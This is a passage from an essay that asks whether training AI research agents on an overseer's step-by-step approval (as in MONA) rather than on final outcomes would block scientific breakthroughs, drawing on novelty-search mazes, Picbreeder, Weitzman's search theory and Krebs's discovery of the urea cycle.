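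This weakens the critics' case for outcome training, because final results are least informative about the kind of chain they describe. Outcome training works well when many projects share steps and when partial success shows in the result. Real research probably has more of this structure than the six-choice example, which helps the critics, but the same structure also gives an overseer more information for judging steps.

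The theorem also does not compare outcome feedback with an overseer's approval, because it uses the true reward for each step. An overseer has to predict a step's value and may make the same error every time. Correcting such an error requires evidence from good records of outcomes, which the overseer's scores don't contain.

The guarantee for learning from totals covers only existing records. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that gather their own data by exploring. The extended guarantee depends on a measure of how well the best possible set of records could cover every policy the agent might consider. In the six-choice example that measure is again a million, so a cleverer choice of experiments does not help. The paper also constructs a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed by an agent that sees only totals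 grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward. Existing algorithms solve the same task easily when they receive a reward at each step.

Chen and colleagues also describe how an agent that learns what is promising from past results can get stuck. If the agent first fits a model of rewards to its data and then explores only as the model recommends, it may keep taking steps that bring in no information to correct the model, in the worst case forever. An agent trained on outcomes can therefore develop a systematic error of its own.

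When training adds up an overseer's marks, as today's process supervision does, it also matters what the marks measure. Jia and colleagues show that each mark should measure how much better a step is than what some reference policy would achieve on average from the same point. An agent that maximises the sum of such marks finds the best policy. If each mark instead predicts the whole reward still to come, the sum can favour a worse policy, because a success at the sixth step would appear in all six predictions and be counted six times. MONA avoids this because it never adds marks from different steps.

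### Robots that must move away from the exit

The argument so far has assumed an overseer who always rejects a necessary step. Experiments with evolutionary algorithms show how a sensible standard can lead an overseer to do this. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, and build the next generation from altered copies of the best. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal.

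Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a score deceptive when following it leads the search away from the goal. They compare this to a woven finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. You first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

To test the idea, they evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time. They ran the same algorithm with three kinds of score. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Another, used in novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing far from where other robots had finished. The third was random. They did 40 runs with each kind of score, with up to 250,000 robots in a run.

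In the harder maze, dead ends lie close to the exit, and a robot has to pass through places much further away to reach the exit. Novelty search found a way through in 39 of the 40 runs, after testing about 35,000 robots on average. Scoring by distance to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and random scoring in 4. In an easier maze with some misleading dead ends, novelty and distance both succeeded in all 40 runs, although distance took three times as long. Random scoring succeeded in 21. So a somewhat misleading standard can still be much better than none, but it becomes useless when it rejects the steps that every solution needs.

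*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less informative the score for approaching it will be. If that is right, judging steps by their closeness to the goal works worst for breakthroughs. Results from two mazes cannot establish this for science, though the easier and harder mazes do differ in the direction the claim predicts.

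These results count against judging steps by their progress toward the goal, but not against approving steps one at a time. Novelty search also selects as it goes along, and gives a robot no credit for what its descendants achieve. A laboratory head who asks of every experiment "does this bring us closer to an enzyme that survives at 70 °C?" is using a standard like the score for distance. If she asks "would this show us something we haven't seen before?", her standard is closer to novelty search. But novelty search scored robots after they had run, when their finishing positions were known, and it could make tens of thousands of attempts. The laboratory head has to judge each experiment before she sees the result, and may have money for only twenty.

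Novelty is not a reliable standard either. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. Biochemistry is similarly open-ended, so an overseer who approved every unfamiliar step would fund many pointless experiments.

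How the judge describes results matters too. In another test, the algorithm recorded only each robot's distance from the exit and rewarded unusual distances. Robots in different parts of the maze then looked the same, and the success count fell to 11 of 40. A laboratory that records only whether an enzyme survives the heat would likewise miss the clumps.

### Pictures that people chose one at a time

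*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name where visitors pick the computer-generated images they like from a set and receive a new set of variations on them. They can repeat this as often as they want and then publish an image, which other visitors can develop further. Each image comes from a small network of mathematical functions, which can grow more complex with every generation. By 2011 users had published more than 7,000 images, including recognisable cars, butterflies and faces, from over 140,000 generations.

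Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six of these images and tried to make the same software find them again, this time with each image set as the target. A program replaced the human visitors and selected images by how closely they matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with a population of 150 images (visitors had seen 15 at a time) and up to 30,000 generations per run.

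| Target image | Generations in the original human search | Successful runs with the image as target, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The ancestors of the skull look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose them because they liked them, and nobody was looking for a skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made a search for the skull worse, because it would have rejected these ancestors more reliably. Judging the steps by resemblance would therefore produce systematic errors even if resemblance were measured very well.

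But the comparison unfairly favors the human visitors, because the researchers chose the skull as a target after someone had found it, and it is one of thousands of images that people might have found interesting. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the skull again from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person. So the experiment does not show that human selection reaches a target chosen in advance more often than a program does. The maze is better evidence on that point, because the searches using all three kinds of score had to find the same exit. Picbreeder is better evidence that a search without a fixed goal can find something valuable.

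It also shows that long chains of approved steps can produce surprises. The skull took 74 generations, and in each one a person chose which image to continue from. As in foresight approval, they could see the present image but not its descendants. The program never rewarded the person who chose the doughnut for what it later led to.

Picbreeder's visitors had no goal that each choice had to serve. A MONA overseer whose project is to find a skull should give the doughnut a low mark, but she can give it a high one if she may also approve steps because they are interesting. This is mathematically compatible with myopic training, but a laboratory with a deadline and a budget may not allow it. On Picbreeder, by contrast, a bad choice wastes only a few seconds, and a visitor can always start again.

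Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, replaced the human visitors with Gemini 2.5, a Google model that can interpret images. The model looked at each set of images, chose which to breed from, and published its favourites. The researchers measured visual variety by how widely the published images spread over the space of possible pictures. Human users scored 0.681. The model in its default setting scored 0.614, almost the same as random choice (0.612). When 1,000 different agents took turns, the score rose to 0.665.

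Giving the model a longer memory of its earlier choices did not reliably help, and one long-memory setting fell to 0.512, well below random choice. In one run at that setting, every image in the top-rated list showed the lid of a soda can and had the highest possible rating. The judge's taste was consistent, so the search kept returning to similar images.

Using many different agents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One agent may pick what another always overlooks, but the archive of the 1,000 agents contains many fine-grained patterns that mean little to a person. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to images that a neural network classifies with confidence but a human cannot recognise. An archive can therefore score well for variety partly because of pictures that only the model rates as interesting.

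*Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) reports a conference talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. She said that optimising too narrowly for a goal misses the intermediate discoveries that lead to it. For example, nobody in the 1800s could have reached the personal computer by improving the abacus, because the computer needed the vacuum tube, which came from work on radio. She suggests that AI research systems should also value novelty and interestingness. Since nobody knows how to measure these, she would for now let a language model judge what a person would find interesting. The soda-can lids suggest that relying on a single model for this would be risky.

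### Discoveries that take decades to confirm

Waiting to see which steps proved useful could correct for an overseer's biased judgement, but for the largest discoveries this may take too long. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes this argument in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026). In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from answers that can be checked automatically. It has worked very well for programming and mathematics, and some people expect it to work as well for science because scientific claims can also be checked.

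Patel replies that the check may take centuries. The ancient Greeks rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth goes round the sun because nearby stars should then appear to shift over the year. The stars do appear to shift, but so slightly that nobody measured it until Friedrich Bessel in 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's, and it was no simpler. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have given his model a lower score than Ptolemy's.

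This is primarily a problem for outcome feedback. An agent can't learn from a reward that arrives after 300 years, and an earlier reward may mislead it. The argument applies mainly to new concepts that change a field's questions. The enzyme laboratory, by contrast, learns within weeks whether a treated sample survives the heat, and an agent could learn a good deal from many such results. Patel's historical cases do not show whether a sense of promise learned from small problems carries over to large ones.

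He also thinks it almost impossible to tell in advance which lines of research will prove productive, which makes it hard for an overseer to judge which steps to approve. But he observes that astronomers accepted the sun-centred system long before 1838, using a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that, he says, nobody understands well enough to put into a training process. An overseer can use this kind of judgement without being able to explain it. By the time it settled the matter, though, astronomers had the work of Kepler and Newton, which an overseer in 1543 did not have.

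Patel's best example for thinking about single steps is a pair of searches for unknown planets. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause this. Astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, so astronomers looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit. Nobody could have told the two cases apart beforehand, but both searches were worth the telescope time, so an overseer should have approved both.

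Her difficulty would have come afterwards. A loyal Newtonian who fails to find the planet can ask for a bigger telescope, then look for a dust cloud that hides it, then check whether a magnetic field is disturbing the instruments. Any of these steps could have led to a triumph for Newton's theory. An overseer who judges them one at a time may reasonably approve each of them and never approve work on a different theory of gravity. Each approval looks sound, but together they are systematically biased towards work that keeps Newton's theory.

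Patel's answer is to keep many lines of research going at once, each pursued by someone unreasonably attached to it. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to contradict this, but his followers defended the idea for most of a century before scientists realised that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights.

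The six-choice example shows why variety among overseers helps. Suppose nine overseers in ten always reject a step that the discovery needs, and the other one in ten judges every step correctly. If twenty laboratories each have their own independently chosen overseer, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them is allowed to take every necessary step. If all twenty answer to the same overseer, or use agents trained on the same overseer's marks, the chance is 10 per cent.

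## Judging a step's promise before its result is in

An overseer can make a systematic error only if her judgments can be right or wrong. When the head of the enzyme laboratory rates a proposed experiment, she has to judge how promising it is. She does not need to predict whether it will work or how much credit it will eventually receive, and a step can be very promising even if it will probably fail.

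### Worth believing and worth pursuing

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two kinds of judgement scientists make about theories. As Fischer (2025) explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists in the "context of acceptance" choose which theory to treat as if it were true, for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. In the "context of pursuit" they choose what to work on. Laudan thought scientists often have good reason to work on a theory that is "less worthy of belief" than its rivals, because otherwise a new theory would never get the work it needs to catch up.

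So promise differs from the probability that a hypothesis is true. Duerr and Fischer's *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which researchers still find worth exploring even though everyone knows it is a gross simplification. A claim can also be so certain that testing it is pointless. *Experiments Should Be Surprising, but Not Too Surprising* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, gives the example of an observatory built to check whether the Sun rises, which would succeed every morning without teaching anyone anything.

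A step's promise also differs from the final value of the work. The search for Vulcan found no planet, but it was as promising beforehand as the search that found Neptune.

Laudan's rule for recognising promise is that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is currently solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more in total. An overseer could apply this rule without predicting results, because the recent rate of progress is on record. Duerr and Fischer object that the rate depends partly on how many people are working. General relativity flourished for about a decade after 1915, then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it revived strongly. An overseer who followed Laudan's rule would have refused to approve work on it for some thirty years, largely because other researchers were working on other things.

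Duerr and Fischer propose that competent evaluators weigh an idea's likely benefits against its costs, looking for signs such as the power to explain, to connect separate phenomena and to suggest further work. They expect reasonable evaluators to disagree, for example about simplicity. Patel judged Copernicus's model no simpler than Ptolemy's. Duerr and Fischer, following the historian Thomas Kuhn, say it explained the planets' general motions much more simply, but that calculating their positions with it took about as much work. Two honest overseers in 1543 could have rated Copernicus's proposal differently, depending on which kind of simplicity they cared about.

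### Which hypothesis to try first

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of which hypothesis to test as a problem of economy. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, a selection from a 1901 text, he observes that disproving a single hypothesis can take "the whole life's labor of a number of able men", while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. In his manuscript for a 1903 lecture, reproduced on FromThePage as *Lowell Lecture VIII*, he makes economy of "money, time, thought, and energy" the leading consideration in choosing among hypotheses.

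Peirce advised trying the simplest hypothesis first, partly because its consequences are the easiest to work out and compare with observation, so a wrong one takes less effort to eliminate. This can mean starting with the less likely hypothesis. Suppose the head of the laboratory has two unrelated explanations for the odd batch and will stop once a test confirms one. The first has a 30 per cent chance of being right and takes ten days to test, while the second has a 10 per cent chance and takes two days. Starting with the likelier explanation takes 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 11.4 days on average, and starting with the quicker test takes 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 days.

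Peirce also saw that ease of testing would not be enough. There are so many possible hypotheses that research is hopeless unless people have a talent for guessing better than chance. He relied on this talent only to choose what to test, not to judge the result. Foresight approval works the same way, with the overseer's guess selecting an experiment that then settles the question. But Peirce thought there was good evidence for the talent in only two areas, the action of mechanical forces and the ways people and some animals think and feel, and neither includes the clumping of proteins in a freezer.

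### An experiment that will probably fail

The enzyme laboratory's second step is to compare proteins to look for a mutation. Even if the head thought a mutation only 10 per cent likely, the step would be useful, because finding no difference would let her stop considering the protein's sequence and look at how the laboratory made and stored the batch. She would refuse the step if she judged it by its chance of success.

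Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives a formula for the expected gain in knowledge from an experiment $E$ with two possible outcomes:

$$EEG(E)=\Pr(O_1)\,EG(O_1)+\Pr(O_2)\,EG(O_2).$$

$O_1$ is the result the experimenters hope for, $O_2$ is the alternative, and $EG$ is what each would teach them. Suppose an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of finding a mutation, and that finding one is worth 20 points and ruling one out is worth 6. The expected gain before costs is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 points, and most of that comes from the result they don't hope for. If the laboratory's equipment could read only half of the protein, the experiment would find a mutation 5 per cent of the time, and a negative result would leave the question open and be worth perhaps 1 point. The expected gain would then fall to 1.95 points. Physics World's *Research funding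 should reward unpredictability* describes a measure of merit by the physicist Bruce Knuteson in which a search for a new particle likewise loses merit if it cannot definitively rule the particle in or out. Knuteson then divides the merit by the cost.

Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate such gains precisely, and uses the formula mainly to compare experiments. The formula also explains an argument physicists made for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Without the Higgs boson, theory predicted that certain particle collisions would have a probability greater than 1 at high enough energies, which is impossible. So the collider would find either the Higgs or something else new. When both outcomes are about equally valuable, how likely each one is hardly matters. Physicists who disagreed about whether the Higgs existed could therefore agree that the experiment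 was worth doing, which is useful when the overseer is a panel.

Arguments of this kind can fail. Fischer requires the experiment to be feasible, the theory behind the guarantee to be plausible, and every possible outcome to be informative. Physicists made a similar case for finding supersymmetry, a proposed family of partner particles, at the same collider. No conclusive evidence for it has appeared, but this did not settle the question because supporters adjusted the principle behind the prediction several times.

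An overseer may also underrate a result she does not want. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. This failure proved more valuable than the result they were looking for, but physicists could see that only after they had special relativity. The formula uses the overseer's advance estimate of the gain, so it would have scored that outcome too low.

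### When judging one step at a time is enough

A good rating has to include what a step makes possible later. The mathematics of sequential decisions gives an exact condition under which such ratings are all an agent needs. Let $s$ be everything known at some point in the project, and $a$ a step the agent could take. The true value of the step is

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

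The first term is the immediate reward, which is negative if the step only costs money. The second is the average value of the best step available in whatever situation $s'$ comes next. It is zero if the project ends there.

Choosing the step with the highest $Q^*$ every time is optimal, which can be proved by working backwards from the last step. Nothing follows the last step, so the highest value there is best by definition. At the step before, the formula already includes the value of choosing the best last step whatever happens, so the highest value is best there too. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first. The optimality proof for MONA also uses this reasoning, with approval equal to the formula's second term.

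The formula accounts for the value of exploration. Suppose one of two salt solutions would protect the enzyme, nobody knows which, and there is only enough enzyme for one full batch. Making the batch subtracts 12 points, and the batch adds 20 if it survives. Choosing a solution blindly is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 − 12 = −2. A small test of both solutions subtracts 1 point, adds none and shows which one works. The laboratory can then make the right batch for a net gain of 8, so the test is worth 7. The test's promise comes entirely from a better choice later, and an overseer can see that without knowing which solution will work.

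Ratings do not have to be perfect. If every rating is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the step the overseer rates highest is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because she can have overrated one and underrated the other by $\varepsilon$ each. Over $T$ steps the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon T$. With six steps and ratings off by at most half a point, she loses at most 6 points. Small errors therefore add up and do not multiply. The six-choice chain was so unforgiving because one wrong choice lost the entire prize, so an overseer who rejected the right option had misjudged it about as badly as possible.

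But to calculate $Q^*$ exactly, the overseer would have to consider every possible continuation of the project, which takes the long-range foresight that critics say she lacks.

### Weitzman's boxes

For one class of problems, the approver does not need to look ahead. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and has its own odds of containing prizes of various sizes. She can open them in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize she finds.

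Weitzman, an economist, gives each box a score that does not depend on the other boxes. It is the sum $z$ that would leave Pandora indifferent between simply taking $z$ and paying to open the box with $z$ to fall back on. If a box costs $c$ and contains a prize $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, opening it improves on $z$ by $p(R-z)$ on average. Setting this equal to the cost gives

$$z=R-\frac{c}{p}.$$

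The best strategy is to open the boxes in order of score, highest first, and stop when the best prize found exceeds the score of every unopened box.

| Option | Prize | Probability | Cost | Average profit if tried alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 0.9 | 4 | 41 | 45.6 |

Pandora should start with option A, even though B looks better by every ordinary standard. One time in five she finds 100 in A and stops, and otherwise she goes on to B. Her average profit in this order is 16 + 0.8 × 41 = 48.8. If she starts with B, she should open A even after finding 50, because that raises her average from 50 to −4 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 56. She therefore always pays for both boxes, and her average profit is 48.0. She ends up with the same prize in either order, but starting with A saves her the cost of B one time in five.

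Weitzman's example is a research department considering two new production processes. The first costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, developing only the first is worth 55.5 on average, and only the second 19.7. Yet starting with the second gives an average of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to guess that the first process should come first.

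An overseer could therefore do well by giving each proposal its own score, if the score is how good a result she would need to have in hand before that proposal stopped being worth trying. If she asks instead which option is more likely to work, or which pays more on average, she will choose B. She can also be quite wrong about the odds and still start with A. If she thinks A has an 8 per cent chance when it really has 20, its score is 50 and she still tries it first. If she thinks it has a 5 per cent chance, its score falls to 20, so she starts with B and usually stops there, and her average profit drops to 42.6. Nearly all of that loss comes from giving up on A too early, since the wrong order alone lowers her average profit by only 0.8.

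If she can afford to open only one box, the long shot loses its advantage and she should take B. A laboratory with a short grant may therefore have good reason to prefer safe projects that a better-funded one would postpone.

The rule requires that Pandora know the odds for every box and that the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. Research often meets neither condition. Nobody had a record of how often freezing improves an enzyme. When calcium failed to protect the ordinary batch, magnesium, a similar metal, became less likely to work too.

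The second condition matters more for the dispute about breakthroughs. In the example of the two salt solutions, the small test is the best first step, but the rule would never choose it because it contains no prize of its own and so has a negative score. Many stepping stones are similar, since much of their value comes from what they reveal about other options. Weitzman thought it plausible that Pandora should favour boxes that tell her about others, but saw no simple rule for this except in the most elementary cases. Unknown odds may be easier to handle. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that a rule based on such scores remains optimal for a large class of ways of learning the odds during the search.

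Weitzman listed other features of laboratory work that his model omits. Pandora cannot open several boxes at once or abandon one halfway when it starts to look hopeless, and no new boxes appear while she searches. He suspected that something like his rule would still apply with these complications, but allowed that this might be "wishful thinking".

### Using what you have or trying something new

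In research, one discovery makes others possible. Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths at Princeton University built a game around this idea in *A Rational Model of Innovation by Recombination*. A player starts with six basic items and has ten actions. With each action, the player can either collect an item's points or try to combine two items into a new one. Collecting points doesn't use up the item. Combining earns no points immediately, but a successful combination produces an item that is worth more than either of its parts and can be used in further combinations.

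The best strategy again comes from a comparison that a player can make one step at a time. Suppose the best item so far is worth $v$ points, $n$ actions remain, a combination succeeds with probability $p$, and success multiplies the item's value by $\omega$. Cashing in for the rest of the round earns $nv$. One more attempt followed by cashing in earns $(n-1)(1+p(\omega-1))v$ on average. The attempt is worthwhile if

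$$n\ge 1+\frac{1}{p(\omega-1)}.$$

So a player should keep combining until too few actions remain and then cash in the best item until the end.

| Chance that a combination works | Growth in value | Fewest actions left to justify trying | Best number of attempts in a round of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.5 times | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 3 times | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 11 | 0 |

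The researchers recruited 210 people online, assigned each to one of these four settings, and told them the chance of success and the growth in value. Everyone played seven rounds. In about two thirds of the rounds, players followed the general shape of the best strategy, trying combinations first and then switching once to cashing in. They also tried more combinations when success was more likely and when the rewards grew faster.

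The second and third settings in the table call for the same number of attempts, but players tried significantly fewer combinations when success was unlikely and the rewards were large. They explored too little in every setting except the last, where many tried combinations even though the best policy was never to try one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that players may dislike risk, and that a taste for novelty may explain the attempts in the last setting.

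An overseer with the same bias would undervalue options like A, which usually fail but give large rewards when they work. That would be the kind of systematic error the critics' argument requires. The evidence is only suggestive, though. The players were members of the public who spent about seven minutes on the game, and they made their own choices, whereas an overseer judges someone else's proposals. Professional habits could weaken or strengthen the bias.

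The players also knew the odds, which scientists seldom do. *Higher Uncertainty Leads to Less Exploration in a Combinatorial Discovery Game* (2024) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, with 300 people, in which players who did not know the success rates explored less than players who did. The researchers' model predicted this, so caution in an unfamiliar field may be a sensible response to ignorance. But it also means an overseer is likely to approve the fewest attempts in the areas she knows least, where new concepts tend to come from.

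The formula for when to stop ignores how good the best idea is because each success multiplies the value. Hong, Wang and Zhao, in *State Sensitivity in an Additive Discovery Game*, studied a version in which each success adds to the value instead. The best policy there is to stop once the best idea so far reaches a certain standard, so an overseer needs to know how far the project has come before she can rate another attempt.

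### Results that no shortcut can reach

A more fundamental objection to judging steps in advance is that some results may be impossible for anyone to foresee, however competent they are. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the Wolfram Language, argues this in *Can AI Solve Science?*. To predict a system without running it, a person or a machine has to find a shortcut through the system's own steps. Wolfram holds that many systems already do computations as sophisticated as any predictor could, so no general shortcut exists. He calls this computational irreducibility. He allows that every such system also has "pockets" of regular behaviour that people can predict, and that science mostly works in these.

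He tested a neural network on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step according to a simple rule about neighbouring cells. The network had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples. It continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but usually got the details of the complicated parts wrong.

If a research step leads into an area of this kind, no overseer can work out where it will end, so the overseer may be unable to determine the exact value $Q^*$ that the optimality result requires. Wolfram does not apply his argument to approval, but a critic could. However, an agent trained on outcomes would have no shortcut either.

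An overseer can judge a step's promise without predicting its result, as the test of the two salt solutions showed, just as a person who cannot predict the next card can still judge whether a bet is worth taking. If a process is irreducible, running it is the only way to learn what it does, which is a reason to approve the run.

In 1981 Wolfram listed every rule of a certain simple kind and ran them all on a computer. He had assumed that simple rules would produce simple behaviour, so he never imagined finding rule 30, whose pattern looks random. In 2000 he searched systematically for the simplest axiom from which all of ordinary logic follows, and found one with six operations, where the simplest known until then had nine. He says he could never have constructed it himself. An overseer who knew no more than he did could have approved both searches, since each covered its possibilities systematically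 and needed little more than computer time.

Wolfram expected the 1981 search to show nothing remarkable, so an overseer who shared his expectations and asked only whether it was likely to surprise them would have refused it. Weitzman's formula shows why its low cost made it worth running anyway. A computer run that costs a hundredth of a point and has one chance in a thousand of finding a prize of 100 scores 100 − 0.01/0.001 = 90, which puts it ahead of option A. The overseer could overestimate its chances several times over and still be right to approve it. A laboratory experiment that costs 4 points scores −3,900 at the same odds and 60 at odds of one in ten, so she has to know which odds are closer to the truth before she can approve it.

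## Past discoveries taken step by step

Whether overseers really refuse the steps that discoveries need is partly a historical question. One way to study it is to list the research steps behind a discovery and ask whether a competent judge who did not know the outcome would have approved each one. This requires records from the time, because scientists who know how the work turned out tend to remember a straighter path than the one they took. The records are unusually good for the discovery of how the body makes urea.

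### Krebs and the urea cycle

Mammals get rid of surplus nitrogen by turning it into urea. By 1930 physiologists had known for decades that the liver makes urea from ammonia and from amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but nobody knew which reactions were involved. Hans Krebs, a German physician, worked out the main reactions in 1931 and 1932. The historian Frederic L. Holmes reconstructed the work from Krebs's laboratory notebooks and summarised it in the encyclopedia entry *Krebs, Hans Adolf*.

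Krebs first proposed his idea to Otto Warburg, a leading biochemist in Berlin, who turned it down. Warburg studied living tissue by keeping thin slices of it in a solution and measuring the gas they took up or gave off. Krebs, then his assistant, suggested using this method to trace the reactions that connect food with the body's waste products. Warburg replied that such experiments didn't interest him and that his laboratory had no space for anyone else's problems. Few people were better placed to judge the idea, but he doesn't seem to have considered whether it was promising. A refusal like this doesn't show how well experts recognise good steps, but it stops the work just as effectively as a considered one.

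Krebs had to leave Berlin in 1930 and found a post at a hospital near Hamburg. To get Warburg's support for a grant to buy measuring instruments, he had to do a study of tumour cells for Warburg that did not much interest him. In April 1931 he moved to Freiburg, where he had a better laboratory, more grant money and no obligation to work on Warburg's problems. In July he began studying urea.

From that point a competent judge would have approved almost every step. Krebs first adapted an existing chemical test for urea to Warburg's instruments, which let him measure very small amounts quickly. From August to October he and Kurt Henseleit, a medical student, ran many experiments that only confirmed that liver slices, and no other animal tissue, make urea from ammonia and amino acids. By October Krebs also knew that tissue slices could be used to study a complex synthesis, which he had wanted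 to find out, though a sceptical overseer might have asked what the three months had achieved.

In November they added various amino acids and some products of carbohydrate breakdown to the slices, to see whether any changed the rate. They included an uncommon amino acid, ornithine, "almost as an afterthought". Combined with ammonia, it raised the rate dramatically, as nothing else had.

Whether an overseer would have approved the ornithine test depends on the size of the step. A plan to try a range of substances and see what changes the rate is easy to approve. If Krebs had had to defend each substance separately, he would have had little to say for ornithine. Chemists knew that the liver splits another amino acid, arginine, into ornithine and urea, but adding a product of a reaction does not normally speed it up, so they would have had reason to expect no effect. The larger step was easier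 to evaluate here. Warburg had also taught Krebs to carry out many experiments without hesitating over whether they were worthwhile. With a method this quick, debating one more flask could easily take longer than running it.

After the surprise, the next questions were obvious. Krebs and Henseleit tested whether chemically related compounds had the same effect, and whether ornithine supplied nitrogen to the urea or only helped form it from ammonia. By February 1932 Krebs knew that the effect was specific to ornithine and that tiny quantities were enough, so ornithine acted as a catalyst, a substance that promotes a reaction without being used up.

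He was sure this had something to do with the splitting of arginine, but for some time he could not see what. In late March or early April he realised that if the liver also had a separate route for turning ornithine into arginine, the ornithine would come back every time the arginine split. On paper, ornithine combined with two molecules of ammonia and one of carbon dioxide to give arginine and water. Four molecules are very unlikely to react at once, so there had to be an intermediate, and he soon identified one, citrulline.

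This was the main conceptual step in the discovery, and Krebs took it by thinking, which needed no one's approval. By the time he had something to propose, he could offer a scheme that explained the known facts and an obvious test of it. He had gone from the first urea experiments to the cycle in about nine months.

Krebs's more famous discovery, the citric acid cycle by which cells extract energy from food, took longer and followed a less direct path. He began looking for the intermediate steps in the breakdown of carbohydrates and fats in 1933 and dropped the work that December, feeling bogged down. In autumn 1936 he and a student, William Johnson, found that muscle tissue makes citric acid, but he told audiences that this appeared to be only a side reaction. In April 1937 he read a paper by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop that proposed how citric acid breaks down, and about six weeks later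 he had worked out the cycle.

An overseer would have had good reason to let Krebs stop in 1933, and no reason in 1936 to rate citric acid higher than Krebs himself did. Nobody foresaw the whole chain of steps. Krebs finished it because he was free to return to the subject and because another laboratory supplied a missing piece. Holmes writes that Krebs did not plan very far ahead and often switched problems when he got stuck, yet in retrospect can be seen pursuing a coherent set of problems throughout his career. The critics' picture of a breakthrough as a long chain of exploratory choices may come partly from looking back in this way.

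### A program that followed surprises

An overseer can approve a step if there is a good reason for it at the time. Deepak Kulkarni and the psychologist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, tried to write such reasons down as explicit rules. In *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988), they credit Holmes's history with making the project possible. Their program, KEKADA, rediscovered the urea cycle.

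*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) describes KEKADA, a program that attaches an expectation to every experiment, for example that liver slices with ornithine and ammonia will make urea at a rate between 2 and 10 units. If the result falls within the range, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis it was testing and goes on. If the rate comes out at 20, it drops what it was doing and generates new hypotheses about the surprise. It may try to make the effect larger by changing the conditions, check whether similar substances produce it, or leave out ingredients one at a time to see which ones matter. Of its 43 rules, 28 apply to any field, 15 to a particular field such as biochemistry, and none only to a particular problem.

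The worked example is another of Krebs's discoveries, that animal tissue combines glutamic acid with ammonia to make glutamine. KEKADA starts with the surprising fact that ornithine gives off ammonia in kidney slices.

1. It changes the conditions to make the effect larger, without success.
2. It tests other amino acids. Four of them turn out to give off ammonia too, so it concludes that amino acids do this in general.
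3. It tests whether the reaction uses oxygen, choosing the amino acid alanine because it is cheap and reactive. The results fit.
4. It measures more amino acids. Glutamic acid yields less of the expected acid product than the others, which is a surprise.
5. It adds arsenite, a poison that should stop any side reaction from using up the missing product and leave the ammonia unchanged. The ammonia rises as well, which is another surprise.
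6. After testing related acids without success, it considers whether ammonia is being consumed in a side reaction. It combines glutamic acid with ammonia and gets glutamine.

An overseer who accepted the program's rules could have approved each of these steps without knowing that glutamine played any part in metabolism. This is good evidence for the defenders' case when a discovery is a new answer to a question that existing chemistry can already express.

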